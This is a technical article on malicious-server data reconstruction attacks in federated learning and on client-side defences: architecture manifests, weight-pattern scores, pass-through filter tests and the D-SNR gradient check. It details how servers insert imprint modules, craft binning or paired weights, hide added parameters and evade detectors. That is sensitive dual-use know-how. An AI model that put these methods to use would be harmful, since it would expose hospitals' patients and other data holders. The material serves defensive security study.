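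Programmers sometimes turn strict mode off, for instance to reuse part of an older network. PyTorch then loads the tensors that match and returns a list of the names it didn't expect, though it still raises an error if a tensor has the right name and the wrong shape. MMEngine, a training library built on PyTorch, uses non-strict loading by default but still reports the mismatches. In both cases the inserted module doesn't run, but a client that never reads the report won't learn of the attempt and may keep training for a server that is looking for another way to attack it. Turning off strict mode to get rid of a loading error also removes the best evidence of tampering the client was likely to get.

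Keras, the usual interface to TensorFlow, is similar. Keras' *Weights-only saving & loading* states that the architecture should be the same as when the weights were saved. A programmer can choose to skip layers that don't match, and Keras then displays a warning for each one. An older option, described in Keras' *save_model_weights_hdf5*, comes closest to ignoring mismatches silently. It loads weights only into layers with the same name, and is off by default.

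Wang and Li are right about a client that builds the network from its own code, and the defaults are somewhat safer than they suggest. But their argument depends on the client's copy of the network being independent of the server. If the server also supplied the code, strict loading compares the server's weights with the server's own network definition, and the two will match. If the server sent a graph, the client may have no separate model to compare it with.

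Loading functions also compare only the parts of a network that contain numbers. Keras skips layers without weights, so a programmer can add or remove them freely. In PyTorch, only layers with trainable parameters or stored statistics have entries in the state dict, as the PyTorch tutorial on CoCalc explains. This is harmless when the client's own code decides which operations run. But if the server supplies the graph or code, it can make changes that no loading function would detect. For example, the unusual activation function in Fowl and colleagues' variant for FedAvg has no weights.

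### Writing a manifest

A client that wants to check more than names and shapes needs an architecture manifest, a signed list that describes the whole network. The participants write it before training starts, from a network definition they have all reviewed. For each layer it records:

- the name and type of the layer, such as convolution or linear
- the shape of every tensor, and whether training changes it
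- the layer's position, and which layers feed into it
- the operations without weights that come before and after it, including activation functions, resizing and shortcuts that skip layers

The manifest also gives the total number of parameters and the expected size of the input and output. It contains no weight values, because those change every round.

Listing the operations takes more care than listing the tensors. The network in Flower's tutorial registers two convolutional layers, three linear layers and a pooling layer. It also applies ReLU four times, but only in the function that passes data through the network, so a client that prints the network's layers in PyTorch won't see ReLU. To record the operations, the participants have to trace an example through the network and write down every step, or include the source code in what they sign.

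The participants can then compute a hash of the manifest, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the text does. A client computes a hash for the model it received in the same way. If the two hashes are equal, the architectures match. If they differ, the client needs the full manifest to find the difference, because the hash doesn't show where it is.

An exact comparison can raise false alarms over harmless differences in notation. For example, PyTorch adds a prefix to every layer name when a network trains on several processors at once, and that alone would change the hash. The participants should agree on one format for layer names. They should also give more weight to the layers' shapes and order than to their names, because the server can give any layer it adds a harmless-sounding name.

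A list of layers produced by the server's code may also be unreliable, because that code could report one network to the client and train a different one. It is safer to compare the code itself with a reviewed copy, or to build the network from the client's own code and accept only weights from the server.

### A ResNet-18 with four extra tensors

Suppose several hospitals agree to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The usual version for images of this size has 20 convolutional layers, 20 batch normalisation layers (which rescale the numbers passing through the network) and one final linear layer. Each convolutional layer has one weight tensor and each of the other layers has two tensors, so the model has 62 parameter tensors, with 11,173,962 parameters in total. The state dict has 122 entries because each batch normalisation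 layer also stores three running statistics that aren't trained.

The server puts an imprint module with 128 bins in front of the agreed model. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the module's first linear layer has 3,072 × 128 weights, the same size as in an example from Wang and Li. With its biases, the layer has 393,344 parameters. A second linear layer turns the 128 outputs back into 3,072 numbers and has 396,288 parameters. The module therefore adds four tensors and 789,632 parameters, which increases the parameter count by 7.1%.

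| | Agreed model | Received model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter tensors | 62 | 66 |
| Parameters | 11,173,962 | 11,963,594 |
| Size at four bytes per parameter | 44.7 MB | 47.9 MB |
| First layer | Convolution, 64 filters | Linear, 3,072 inputs and 128 outputs |
| Second layer | Batch normalisation | Linear, 128 inputs and 3,072 outputs |
| Input and output of the network | 3,072 numbers in, 10 classes out | 3,072 numbers in, 10 classes out |

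As the last row shows, the module's output is the size of an image, as in Zhao and colleagues' LOKI module. The model therefore still runs, and the client can't count on a crash to reveal the insertion.

The percentage depends heavily on the size of the network behind the module. Flower's tutorial network has 62,006 parameters, and the same module would make it almost fourteen times as large. In a network with a billion parameters, the module would account for less than 0.1%. Clients should therefore compare exact parameter counts instead of setting a limit on growth.

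A server could also hide the extra parameters by removing others. In the last block of this ResNet-18, each channel that passes between the two convolutions accounts for 9,218 parameters. If the server removes 86 of the 512 channels, the total falls to 11,170,846, within 0.03% of the agreed number. A client who remembers only that the model should have "about 11.2 million parameters" would see nothing wrong, but the list of tensors would still show four additions and several changed shapes.

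At this image size, Fowl and colleagues' two-row module for copying a single image adds two tensors with a total of 6,146 parameters, or 0.06% of the model. An exact comparison also reveals this module.

| Change by the server | Tensor names and shapes | Parameter count | Operations and connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module with 128 bins | Different | Different | Different |
| The same module, with 86 channels removed elsewhere | Different | Almost the same | Different |
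| Another activation function | Same | Same | Different |
| Binning weights in a linear layer that was already there | Same | Same | Same |

If the manifest is complete and the client has an accurate description of the received model, any added layer produces a difference, and an unaltered model produces none. The check then detects inserted modules with a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero. These rates get worse only when one of those conditions fails, and how often that happens depends on the deployment. The check cannot detect the case in the last row of the table, because the received architecture there is the agreed one.

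### Who decides the architecture

Researchers disagree about whether clients can meet those conditions. Carletti and colleagues argue that inserted layers are easy to detect because participants agree on the architecture beforehand, and Wang and Li go further, calling such insertions beginners' mistakes. Wang and Li reason from how loading functions behave, while Carletti and colleagues credit earlier work with detecting the imprint module and LOKI and leave both out of their own tests. Neither conclusion is based on measurements of how often clients notice inserted layers.

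Fowl and colleagues, who let the server define the architecture, considered having clients validate the incoming parameters but rejected the idea, writing that "we do not believe a defender can win by model analysis". They argue that a server can disguise the module's weights. This is a good argument against relying on clients to judge from the weights alone whether a layer is malicious, but it doesn't apply to a client who knows the layer shouldn't be there, because that client doesn't have to interpret its weights.

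Zhao and colleagues give a different reason. LOKI targets systems in which hundreds of clients, typically phones, take part in each round, and they write that such clients lack the power to verify a model thoroughly. If they mean computing power, this isn't a convincing reason to skip checking the architecture. Comparing a few hundred names and shapes, or a single hash, takes far less computation than one training step. But a phone usually has no reference to compare against, because its owner never agreed to an architecture and has no way of judging one. The company that wrote the app could include a manifest in it, so that the server couldn't change the architecture without an app update. This would help against a rogue employee or an intruder who controls only the server, but not against the company, which writes both the app and the manifest.

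Both sides can therefore be right about different systems:

| Deployment | Who sets the architecture | What happens to an inserted module |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals install a reviewed network themselves and receive only weights | The participants | Loading fails, or leaves the module out |
| Hospitals receive code and weights from the server | The server or a researcher, unless someone reviews the code | The module runs unless a site compares the code or the model with a reference |
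| Phones run a graph from the app's maker | The app's maker | The module runs |

The middle row matters most in practice because its clients have the staff to check a model but get no automatic protection from the loading function. Both frameworks offer them some help. When jobs are not allowed to bring their own code, FLARE builds only components from a list that each site controls, and the job fails if a site has no list. NVIDIA's *Unsafe Component Detection* explains that the supplied list deliberately leaves out model classes, so each site has to review the network's class and add it before training. A site that does this has in effect agreed on an architecture.

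This check has two weaknesses. A site can approve an entire package with one entry, which approves every network in it. FLARE also skips the check when a job is allowed to bring its own code, because the site has already agreed to run unfamiliar code. The site can refuse that permission, and NVIDIA states that the central server can't override its decision. For jobs that run in protected hardware, NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI Deployment Guide* requires all custom code to be in the software image before the job runs, which gives reviewers a fixed version to examine.

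Flower (2026) uses signed reviews instead. A reviewer downloads a project's bundle, inspects it and signs it. Each site keeps a list of reviewers it trusts, and its SuperNode can block any bundle that none of them has signed. Flower argues that separate reviews don't scale, because 100 hospitals would have to examine the same code 100 times, and the group would be only as secure as its least careful member. The second point is too strong for data theft, because a careless hospital that accepts an imprint module mainly exposes its own patients, and one careful hospital can warn the others. Shared reviewers save a lot of work, but a module that one of them overlooks can reach every site that trusts that reviewer. A site with especially sensitive data could reasonably require signatures from two independent reviewers.

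Flower still described the signing feature as a preview in May 2026. A signature also covers only the bundle. The weights arrive separately in every round, so a server can still put malicious values into a network that reviewers have approved.

### A module that was there from the start

A client without an agreed manifest might record the first model it receives and compare later ones with that. This catches a module inserted partway through training, but not one present in the first round. Fowl and colleagues point out that an inserted layer can start with ordinary random weights and train like any other layer until the server chooses to send the binning weights. The architecture doesn't change when this happens, so the client finds no difference. Carletti and colleagues have each client keep a copy of the last trained model, but for the same reason, comparing a new model's structure with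 that copy can't reveal a module the copy already contains.

The participants can defend against this only when they write the manifest, by asking what each layer is for. In the ResNet-18 above, the module compresses a picture from 3,072 numbers to 128 and then expands it again before the first convolution. Discarding most of the picture that early serves no purpose in an ordinary image classifier. The module is harder to spot in a network for tables of patient records, because many legitimate networks for such data begin with a linear layer.

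Even an architecture that all participants chose openly can make reconstruction easier. Fowl and colleagues observe that many studies of honest-but-curious servers used networks on which reconstruction works especially well, such as very wide networks or those with special activation functions. They suggest that such designs could themselves count as malicious. A match between the received architecture and the agreed one therefore shows that nobody changed the design after it was agreed, but not that the design was safe.

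### Legitimate upgrades

Projects change their models for legitimate reasons. If the hospitals add two classes to their ResNet-18, the last layer needs 1,026 more parameters, and a client with the old manifest will raise a false alarm. It would be a mistake to prevent this by tolerating small differences in parameter count, because a tolerance of 1% would let through about 111,000 extra parameters, enough for eighteen copies of the two-row module that copies a single image.

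A better procedure is to write a new manifest that lists and explains every difference from the old one, and to sign it before the new model arrives. A server can more easily insert a module during an upgrade, because clients expect the numbers to change. The reviewers therefore have to account for each new tensor, and the server's operator shouldn't be the only one who signs. In the example, only the shapes of the last layer's weights and biases should change, and no new tensors should appear.

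The manifest should also name the project and version it belongs to. Flower allows several projects with different architectures to share the same sites, so a network's approval applies only to its own project. Otherwise, a server could send the clients of an image project a network with a large linear layer at the front that reviewers had approved for tabular data. Flower's signatures already apply to a specific version of a bundle, so each upgrade needs a new signature.

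### Tampered training code

*Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that altered training code can leak private data while the model keeps its agreed structure. A server that supplies the training code can therefore use this attack without causing a mismatch in the manifest of the network, however detailed the manifest is.

Where clients receive code, the agreed reference therefore has to include the training loop and its libraries as well as the network. Reviewers also have to read the code. The same paper notes that even widely used machine-learning repositories often rely on basic tests, such as whether the output has the right shape, and altered code can pass those. A signature on a bundle gives little assurance if the bundle downloads more packages while running. FLARE's component for running Flower projects has a setting, off by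 default, that permits such downloads. Clients that write their own training loop and accept only weight values avoid most of this risk, though they still depend on the libraries they install.

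## Inspecting the weights of suspicious layers

The architecture check can't reveal binning weights in a linear layer that belongs to the agreed network, and a client that got its network from the server may have no manifest to compare it with. In both cases the client can examine the weights. To copy data, most attacks need the units of a layer to relate to one another in particular ways that ordinary training rarely produces.

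This check needs neither private data nor an earlier model for comparison, so a client can run it before training, even in the first round. Carletti and colleagues' version took only 0.16 seconds for a ResNet-18 and 2.1 seconds for a small network with larger linear layers, on a powerful data-centre processor. The client should repeat the check in every round, since a server can send harmful weights in a single round after months of harmless ones.

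### Four scores for each linear layer

Carletti and colleagues' Algorithm 1 goes through a model's linear layers one at a time. Each layer has $n$ biases and an $n \times d$ weight matrix $W$, with one row per unit and one column per input. The algorithm computes four scores from each layer's weights and biases.

Neuron diversity is the average distance between two rows:

$$D = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\lVert W_i - W_j\rVert_2$$

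The units in an honest layer respond to different features, so their rows lie far apart. $D$ is zero if all units measure the same quantity, as in the basic imprint module.

Weight entropy describes how widely the weights spread over different values. The client divides the range of values into levels and finds the share $p_l$ of weights at each level $l$:

$$H = -\sum_l p_l \log_2 p_l$$

If all weights are equal, $H$ is zero. If they spread evenly over 32 levels, it is 5 bits.

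The rank ratio shows how many rows are independent of one another:

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{rank}(W)}{\min(n,d)}$$

The rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) have rank 1, because the second is twice the first. Random rows almost always have the highest possible rank, so $R$ is 1.

The bias score combines two yes-or-no tests. The first is positive if the biases increase from each unit to the next, $b_1 < b_2 < \dots < b_n$. The second is positive if the gaps between neighbouring biases are equal to within a tolerance $\tau_B$.

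A single suspicious score is enough to flag the model. The client then stops training and notifies the server, which is an odd step when the server is the suspect. Carletti and colleagues give three settings for the thresholds:

| The client flags a layer if | Conservative | Standard | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron diversity $D$ is below | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Weight entropy $H$ is below | 2 | 3 | 4 |
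| Rank ratio $R$ is below | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The settings don't specify $\tau_B$ or the number of levels in the entropy score, so anyone who implements the algorithm has to choose them.

### A 128-bin module worked by hand

Carletti and colleagues did not run their detector on inserted modules, so the scores below are calculated from the module's design, not measured. The example is the module from the ResNet-18 comparison, whose first linear layer has 128 units and 3,072 inputs. If that layer measures average brightness, each of its weights is 1/3,072.

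All 128 rows are identical, so $D$ is 0, the rank is 1, and $R$ is 1/128, or 0.008. All the weights are equal, so $H$ is 0. Each score is far below even the conservative threshold.

An ordinary layer of the same size looks very different. PyTorch draws the starting weights of a linear layer uniformly from the range between $-1/\sqrt{d}$ and $1/\sqrt{d}$. Each weight has a variance of $1/(3d)$, so the squared distance between two rows averages $d \times 2/(3d) = 2/3$, and the distance is about 0.82 regardless of the layer's size. For this layer, $R$ is 1, and with 32 levels $H$ is 5.

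The bias tests work less well. The module's biases are the negatives of its cut-offs, so they fall from one unit to the next as the cut-offs rise. The printed algorithm tests only for rising biases and would miss them. The test for equal gaps would probably miss them too, because if brightness follows a normal distribution, the outermost bins are about 13 times as wide as those in the middle. A client should at least test for falling biases as well.

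Wang and Li plotted the weights and biases of an imprint layer of this size, which they produced with the default settings of Fowl and colleagues' published code. This version measures a cosine wave instead of brightness. Each input has the same weight in all 128 bins. Along a row, the weights fall from the largest value to the smallest and rise again, and the pattern repeats every 192 inputs. The biases fall steadily except for the first, so a test that requires a perfect order would miss this layer. Counting the steps between neighbouring biases that go in the same direction is more reliable. In this layer, 126 of 127 steps go down, compared with about half in a random order.

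| Score | Untrained PyTorch layer | Brightness module | Cosine module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron diversity | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank ratio | 1 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Weight entropy, 32 levels | 5.0 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Rising biases | No | No | No |

The entropy score catches only the brightness module, because the cosine module's weights take many different values. Trained weights often roughly follow a normal distribution, with most values near the middle, and a layer of this size with normally distributed weights scores about 3.9 at 32 levels. The aggressive setting would flag that benign layer for low entropy but pass the cosine module. Neuron diversity and rank ratio are therefore the more reliable scores for this type of module.

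### Honest layers that raise an alarm

Some benign layers fail these tests only because they have few units. A classifier with two classes may end in a layer with two biases. These have only one gap between them, so the test for equal gaps always flags the layer. With three classes, random biases are in rising order one time in six. A network that predicts a single number has one unit in its last layer, which makes the formula for $D$ divide by zero. A client can avoid these problems by skipping the bias and diversity tests on layers with only a few units.

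Starting values cause other false alarms. Keras sets all biases to zero by default, so in the first round every gap is zero and the equal-gap test is positive. Projects that fine-tune a language model often train only small added matrices, called low-rank adapters, and usually start one matrix of each pair at zero, so that matrix's diversity and rank are also zero.

Ignoring all-zero matrices for this reason would be risky. Wang and Li describe an attack on transformers in which the server switches off the attention layers, which normally mix information between the words of a text. The server sets the query weights to zero and makes other attention weights pass part of their input through unchanged. Algorithm 1 would flag the zero matrix if the client includes attention weights among the linear layers. The client should therefore accept an all-zero matrix only where the agreed starting values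 include one.

The diversity threshold also depends on the scale of the weights. If an honest layer has weights a thousand times smaller than usual, its $D$ is a thousand times smaller too, and the standard threshold flags it. Dividing each row by its norm before comparing rows fixes this. The client can also check individual pairs of rows, not only the average, and list any pair that points in almost exactly the same or opposite directions. The algorithm already compares every pair, so this adds little work.

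Algorithm 1's own false alarm rate is unknown because Carletti and colleagues always ran it together with two tests on local data. The combined detector wrongly flagged up to 34% of honest rounds in one configuration, but they attribute the worst rates mainly to one of the other tests.

### Filters that pass the image through

To use the linear layers at the end of an image classifier, the server has to get the picture through the convolutions in recoverable form. It can do this with pass-through filters like those in LOKI, which have a single 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere. Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, proposed a simple test for such filters. For each filter in the first convolutional layer, the client divides the largest entry by the sum of all the others, ignoring minus signs:

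$$T = \frac{\max_j |w_j|}{\sum_j |w_j| - \max_j |w_j|}$$

A 3-by-3 filter for colour images has 27 entries. If they are all equal, $T$ is 1/26, or about 0.04. Normally distributed random entries typically give about 0.12. When $T$ is 1, one entry is as large as all the others together. $T$ is infinite for a perfect pass-through filter.

Garov and colleagues computed this ratio for twelve networks trained on CIFAR-10. Eight were snapshots from honest training, and four were malicious networks that the researchers had made with SEER, an attack in which the server trains the harmful weights instead of setting them by hand. All twelve ratios were below 0.3, so a low ratio doesn't rule out tampering.

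Twelve networks trained on one dataset are also a narrow basis for a threshold. A 3-by-3 filter for greyscale images has only nine entries, and if these are random and normally distributed, the ratio is typically about a third, so a limit near 1 is safer than one at 0.3. PyTorch has an initialisation scheme that deliberately creates pass-through filters, although Garov and colleagues write that these never occur naturally. The client therefore needs to know how the participants agreed to initialise the network. It should also report filters that contain only zeros, because LOKI uses many of them and the formula is undefined for them.

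The test should cover every convolutional layer, not just the first. In ARES, Gong and colleagues give the first layer ordinary random filters and use pass-through filters from the second layer onwards. They can reconstruct a picture after one layer of random mixing because most pictures can be described by fairly few wave patterns. Each further random layer, with its ReLU, makes reconstruction harder, so the later layers have to pass their input on. Garov and colleagues' original test would find nothing unusual in such a model.

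Researchers disagree about how much an attacker gains by passing pictures through a deep network. Garov and colleagues think realistic networks cannot transmit a picture faithfully, because they shrink it. Fowl and colleagues placed their module at several depths in a ResNet-18 and recovered reduced versions of 224-by-224-pixel photographs. The recovered pictures were 56 by 56 pixels with the module before the first block of layers, 28 by 28 before the third, 14 by 14 before the fourth and 7 by 7 near the end. A face can easily be recognisable at 56 pixels, but a 7-pixel picture shows little more than patches of colour. The attack is therefore a real threat in the early layers of such a network and a weak one at its end, where the ordinary linear layer is.

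Setting all the convolutions in a ResNet-18 to pass-through leaves many traces, because it changes 98% of the weights, according to Garov and colleagues. To place their modules deep in a network, Fowl and colleagues also had to neutralise the batch normalisation layers and set the residual paths (the main computation in each block, which a shortcut bypasses) to zero.

### Attacks that reuse existing layers

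Later attacks change only the weights because their designers expect clients to notice a new layer. But a linear layer at the end of the network leaks only a processed version of the image, and the attacks differ mainly in how they recover the original from it.

Boenisch and colleagues' trap weights make it likely that each unit responds to very few examples. In a convolutional network, the server combines these weights with pass-through filters. According to Gong and colleagues, this works properly only if no input is negative. Projects usually shift pixel values so that their average is zero, and the first ReLU then sets every below-average value to zero.

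Scale-MIA, published by Shi and colleagues in 2025, applies binning to the linear layers that the classifier already has. The server recovers the processed version of each picture and turns it back into an image with a decoder, a network it trained on similar pictures. The client never sees the decoder, but the linear layer has identical rows and ordered biases, as an imprint module does. Gong and colleagues point out that the decoder works less well on kinds of images it wasn't trained on.

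A third attack, which Wang, Velipasalar and Gursoy published in 2024, arranges the units in pairs, with one unit's weights and bias a negative multiple of the other's. Suppose the first unit has weights (1, −2) and bias 0.5, and the second has weights (−2, 4) and bias −1. For the input (3, 1), the first gives 1.5 and the second gives −3, which ReLU turns into zero. At most one unit in a pair is active for any input, which lets the server work out the layer's input from the gradients. The server also replaces the convolutional filters with pairs, one with positive weights and one with negative, that add up the pixels in small regions and so keep information about position. Diana, Xu and colleagues point out in *No More Guessing* (2026) that the attack needs each example in the batch to belong to a different class.

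The design of each attack suggests which check should reveal it:

| Attack | What the server changes | Check most likely to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Trap weights in a convolutional network | Rescaled weights, pass-through filters | Filter ratio |
| Scale-MIA | Identical rows, ordered biases | Diversity and rank |
| Paired weights | Rows that are negative multiples of each other, summing filters | Rank |
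| ARES in a convolutional network | Identical rows, ordered biases, pass-through filters after the first layer | Diversity, rank, and filter ratio in later layers |

Of the entries in this list, Carletti and colleagues tested only Scale-MIA and paired weights, and their combined detector caught both every time. The other entries are inferred from the designs and still need testing.

The choice of threshold matters for paired weights. Their diversity is high, because opposite rows lie even further apart than random ones. Their filter ratio is low, because a summing filter has many similar entries. The best clue is the rank, which is at most 50 for 100 units in 50 pairs, so $R$ is at most 0.5. The standard setting flags this, but the conservative setting flags only values below 0.5, so a ratio of exactly 0.5 passes. Carletti and colleagues report that detection stayed close to perfect with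 conservative thresholds, but their published curve is for Scale-MIA, whose identical rows are much easier to catch. They write that their other configurations behaved similarly, possibly because other parts of the detector make up for the rank test. A client that runs only the weight checks should use the standard setting for rank.

### Networks that begin with a linear layer

Networks for tables of numbers, such as patient records or bank transactions, often consist entirely of linear layers with ReLUs between them, so the first linear layer receives the raw record. A server that wants the data only has to choose that layer's weights and biases. It doesn't need to insert a module, pass anything through convolutions or train a decoder.

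Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi show that a malicious layer may not need unusual weights. They describe three ways for a malicious server to prepare the first layer before a client computes any gradients. One changes the weights, as trap weights do. The other two change the biases, and one of these needs no sample of data similar to the client's. Three of the four scores in Algorithm 1 ignore the biases, so they would miss the attack if the weights kept their ordinary random values. Detection would then depend on whether the biases were in order or evenly spaced.

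Diana and colleagues published an attack specific to this situation in April 2026. Earlier attackers who reconstructed tables could not be sure whether a row of plausible numbers was a genuine record or a mixture of two, because people can't judge such a row by eye as they can a photograph. The new attack lets the server prove whether a reconstructed row is genuine.

The server gives every unit in the first layer the same weights and spaces the biases evenly over the possible range, so that the units divide the records into slices, much like the bins of an imprint module. In the next round it divides each occupied slice more finely and changes the last layer, which changes how strongly each record affects the gradient. If a slice contains only record A, the server might read 2A in one round and 5A in the next, which are multiples of each other. If it contains A and B, the server might read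 2A + 3B and then 4A + B, which are not. The proportions in a mixture almost certainly change between rounds, so the server can treat a slice with consistent readings as a single isolated record, leave it alone, and search the other slices further. The proof assumes that the records in a slice are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

Diana and colleagues tested this on 2,048 census records from California, using a network with 1,000 units in its first layer. The server recovered every record within 11 rounds, with no false ones, and could confirm the complete set in the next round. An earlier attack by the same group needed 20 rounds, even with information about the data that a real attacker wouldn't have. The new attack also recovers the value the model is meant to predict, here the person's income.

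FedAvg weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. Over 30 rounds, the server recovered between 25% and 84% of 1,024 records, depending on the batch size and the number of local passes over the data. False reconstructions became more common but stayed below 20% of the total in most configurations.

The paper does not test detection. It assumes that clients trust the server and use the weights they receive without checking them. Diana and colleagues discuss visibility only in passing. They write that changing the later layers in every round makes the attack less detectable than their earlier one, which kept those layers fixed, and that a server can give the later layers realistic-looking weights.

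Neither remark helps to hide the first layer. Its rows are all identical, so $D$ is 0. $R$ is 1/18, or about 0.06, in the test on house prices, where the records have 18 features, and 0.002 for a dataset of smartphone movements with 561 features. The biases are in rising order, and in the first round they are also evenly spaced, so both bias tests are positive. Algorithm 1 should therefore flag the published attack on three of its four scores. In the census test, the later layers also contained only positive weights, whereas about half the weights in an ordinary untrained layer are negative. The attack needs many rounds with the same client and the same records, so a client that checks its model every round has many chances to notice it.

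### Whether a server can disguise the pattern

Fowl and colleagues explain in an appendix why they doubt model analysis. They accept that a client who computed the rank of every linear layer would find that the plain module has rank 1, but they argue that a server can easily disguise the repetition without weakening the attack much.

Others reply that the server has to hide several things at once and still recover the data clearly. The weight rows must look different and independent, the biases must look unordered, and the filters must seem to extract features. Garov and colleagues argue that trying to hide pass-through filters would further damage reconstructions that are already poor. Wang and Li think that, in general, an attack can't be both highly effective and well hidden.

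The strength of this reply depends on which patterns the attack needs. A server can remove some of them with little loss, but others are essential. For example, subtracting one bin from the next cancels the unwanted images only if both rows measure the same quantity. Essential patterns are a good basis for detection, but newer attacks have fewer of them. Gong and colleagues' attack doesn't need identical connections in the layer after the bins if the server can infer the labels of the examples it recovers. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's peeling works on rows that measure different quantities. These attacks support Fowl and colleagues' doubts, at least about checks that look for one known pattern.

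Neither side has tested its argument against a server that adapts to the checks. Fowl and colleagues report no results for a disguised module, and Garov and colleagues give no measurements for concealed filters. Carletti and colleagues ran each attack with its original code and published settings, so the attacks were not adapted to avoid Algorithm 1. They report a perfect detection rate, but it could be much lower against a server that knows which scores the client computes.

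SEER comes closest to such a test, because Garov and colleagues designed it to avoid the visible patterns of earlier attacks. It passed their filter test. Carletti and colleagues detect it by comparing how the new model and the client's previous one behave on the client's own data, rather than relying on Algorithm 1.

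## Testing the received model on local data

A client can also run the received model on its own data and examine the resulting losses, gradients and weight changes. This might detect malicious weights that look ordinary, such as those of SEER. Nothing leaves the client's machine during the test, so a client that finds a problem can still withhold its update. Researchers have proposed three such tests, mostly for attacks on existing layers. Only one has a published result for an inserted module, which it failed to detect.

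### When one example dominates the batch

Garov and colleagues proposed the disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio, or D-SNR, to detect attacks that keep one example's gradient and suppress the rest of the batch. The best known of these is the fishing attack, which Wen and colleagues published in 2022. The server changes the last layer so that one example's gradient outweighs all the others, which in effect reduces the batch to one example, and then reconstructs that example with the usual search.

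To calculate D-SNR, the client computes a separate gradient for each example in its batch. In each linear or convolutional layer, it measures the norm of every example's gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and divides the largest norm by the sum of the others:

$$\text{D-SNR} = \max_{W}\ \frac{\max_i \lVert G_i \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert G_i \rVert - \max_i \lVert G_i \rVert}$$

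Here $G_i$ is example $i$'s gradient for the weights $W$ of one layer. The client takes the highest ratio found in any layer, because isolating an example in one layer is enough to expose it.

If all eight examples in a batch have a gradient norm of 1, the ratio is 1/7, or 0.14, the lowest value possible for a batch of that size. If one has a norm of 10 and the other seven have norms of 0.1, the ratio is 10/0.7, or about 14. The average gradient that the client would send then consists almost entirely of one example's gradient. The client has to run this test on the same batch it will use for its update, since another batch could give a very different result.

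Researchers use different limits. Garov and colleagues flag a batch when D-SNR exceeds 5, while Wang and Li give the limit as 1, the point at which one example's gradient is as large as all the others combined. The original fishing attack has an infinite D-SNR, so Garov and colleagues weakened it to four different strengths and ran each on 100 batches of 128 images:

| Strength of the fishing attack | Batches with a good reconstruction | Of these, not flagged |
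|---|---|---|
| 400 | 77 | 4 |
| 100 | 63 | 8 |
| 50 | 52 | 4 |
| 12.5 | 8 | 1 |

The test missed 17 of the 200 successful attacks, so its true positive rate was 91.5%. Garov and colleagues write that the attack always fails when D-SNR is in the normal range, a slightly stronger claim than these results support. Lowering the limit to 1 might catch some of the 17, but it would probably also flag more honest models.

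Garov and colleagues don't give a false positive rate. They measured D-SNR on eight snapshots of an honestly trained network and describe high values as rare. High values can occur when a network has overfitted, or nearly memorised its training examples. Most examples then have tiny gradients, so the gradient of one that the network still gets wrong can dominate the update. Garov and colleagues consider an alarm correct in this case, because the update exposes that example whether or not the server intended it. A high D-SNR is therefore a good reason to withhold an update but weak evidence that the server is dishonest.

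D-SNR can also miss a server that amplifies several examples at once. If a server amplifies four examples in a batch of 64 to a norm of 10 and leaves the other sixty at 0.1, D-SNR is 10/36, or 0.28. This is below both limits, although the attacker has to separate only four images instead of 64. Garov and colleagues note that the ratio extends easily to several examples. Comparing the four largest norms with the rest gives 40/6, or 6.7.

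### Why D-SNR misses an imprint module

Wang and Li put the 128-bin imprint module in front of a ResNet-18 and measured D-SNR in each monitored layer. The values stayed close to 0, as they had been before the attack. The module exposes many examples at once by giving them different rows of the gradient, so no single example needs to dominate. D-SNR doesn't detect this because it compares only the total size of each example's gradient, not which rows it occupies.

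A small example shows how little the module changes D-SNR. Suppose eight images fall into eight different bins and are otherwise equal, and the image in bin k activates k units. The norm grows with the square root of the number of active units, so the norms run from 1 to 2.83. The seven smaller norms add up to 13.5, so D-SNR is 2.83/13.5, or 0.21, which is barely above the minimum of 0.14. The server can still recover all eight images by subtracting neighbouring rows.

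The two-row module for copying a single image can escape detection in the same way. If its bin lies in the middle of the brightness range, about half the batch activates the rows, and the server isolates the single image only through the subtraction. If the server sets the bin at the top of the range, only one image may activate the layer, in which case D-SNR becomes infinite.

Wang and Li also give a simpler possible explanation for the low D-SNR values, which is that the calculation left out the inserted layer. A client should check that its program covers every layer of the model it received, rather than a fixed list of the layers it expected. Even then, a low D-SNR is weak evidence about whether the model contains an inserted module.

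### SEER and the role of batch normalisation

D-SNR fails against SEER for a different reason, which is that the target image's gradient doesn't have to be larger than the others. The server trains the model's weights together with a secret decoder, which keeps the gradient of one image, such as the brightest in the batch, and cancels the rest. Suppose the decoder subtracts the second entry of a gradient from the first. Two unwanted images have the gradients (3, 3) and (5, 5), and the target has (4, 2). The sum is (12, 10), and the decoder turns it into 2, which comes entirely from the target. The client sees three gradients of similar size, of which the target's is not the largest, and the D-SNR is 0.81. In the comparison with the fishing attack, SEER recovered an image from 90 of 100 batches, and neither D-SNR nor the filter test flagged any of them.

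Wang and Li argue that SEER is nevertheless impractical because it depends on batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer subtracts the batch average from each input and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so the network's output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. This lets the server train the network to respond to the brightest image in any batch. Without such layers, the network processes each image separately and can only apply a fixed brightness limit, which singles out one image in about 37% of large batches, as with the two-row module.

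Many newer networks use layer normalisation or group normalisation, which treat each image separately. Batch normalisation can also reduce accuracy in federated learning when clients hold different kinds of data. Wang and Li conclude that SEER is ineffective against most modern networks, but they support this only with analysis, not experiments. Their bound would still let a server steal an image from more than one batch in three. Garov and colleagues tested a version of SEER that relies less on comparisons within the batch, and its success rate for the brightest image fell from 94% to 54%. The network they used still contained batch normalisation layers, so the result doesn't show how SEER performs without them. Networks such as ResNet-18, which the hospitals in the earlier example chose, normally have these layers.

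Wang and Li also expect FedAvg to defeat attacks that use trained weights, because a client's local steps overwrite what the server prepared. They cite how quickly SEER fades. Garov and colleagues let eight clients train a SEER model further and then tried the unchanged decoder. It still worked on 94% of batches after two rounds and 89% after three, but on only 26% after four and 6% after five. The fading protects a client less than it seems to, since the server needs only one round and can send fresh weights later. The experiment also used one step per round, so it doesn't show what many local steps within a single round would do.

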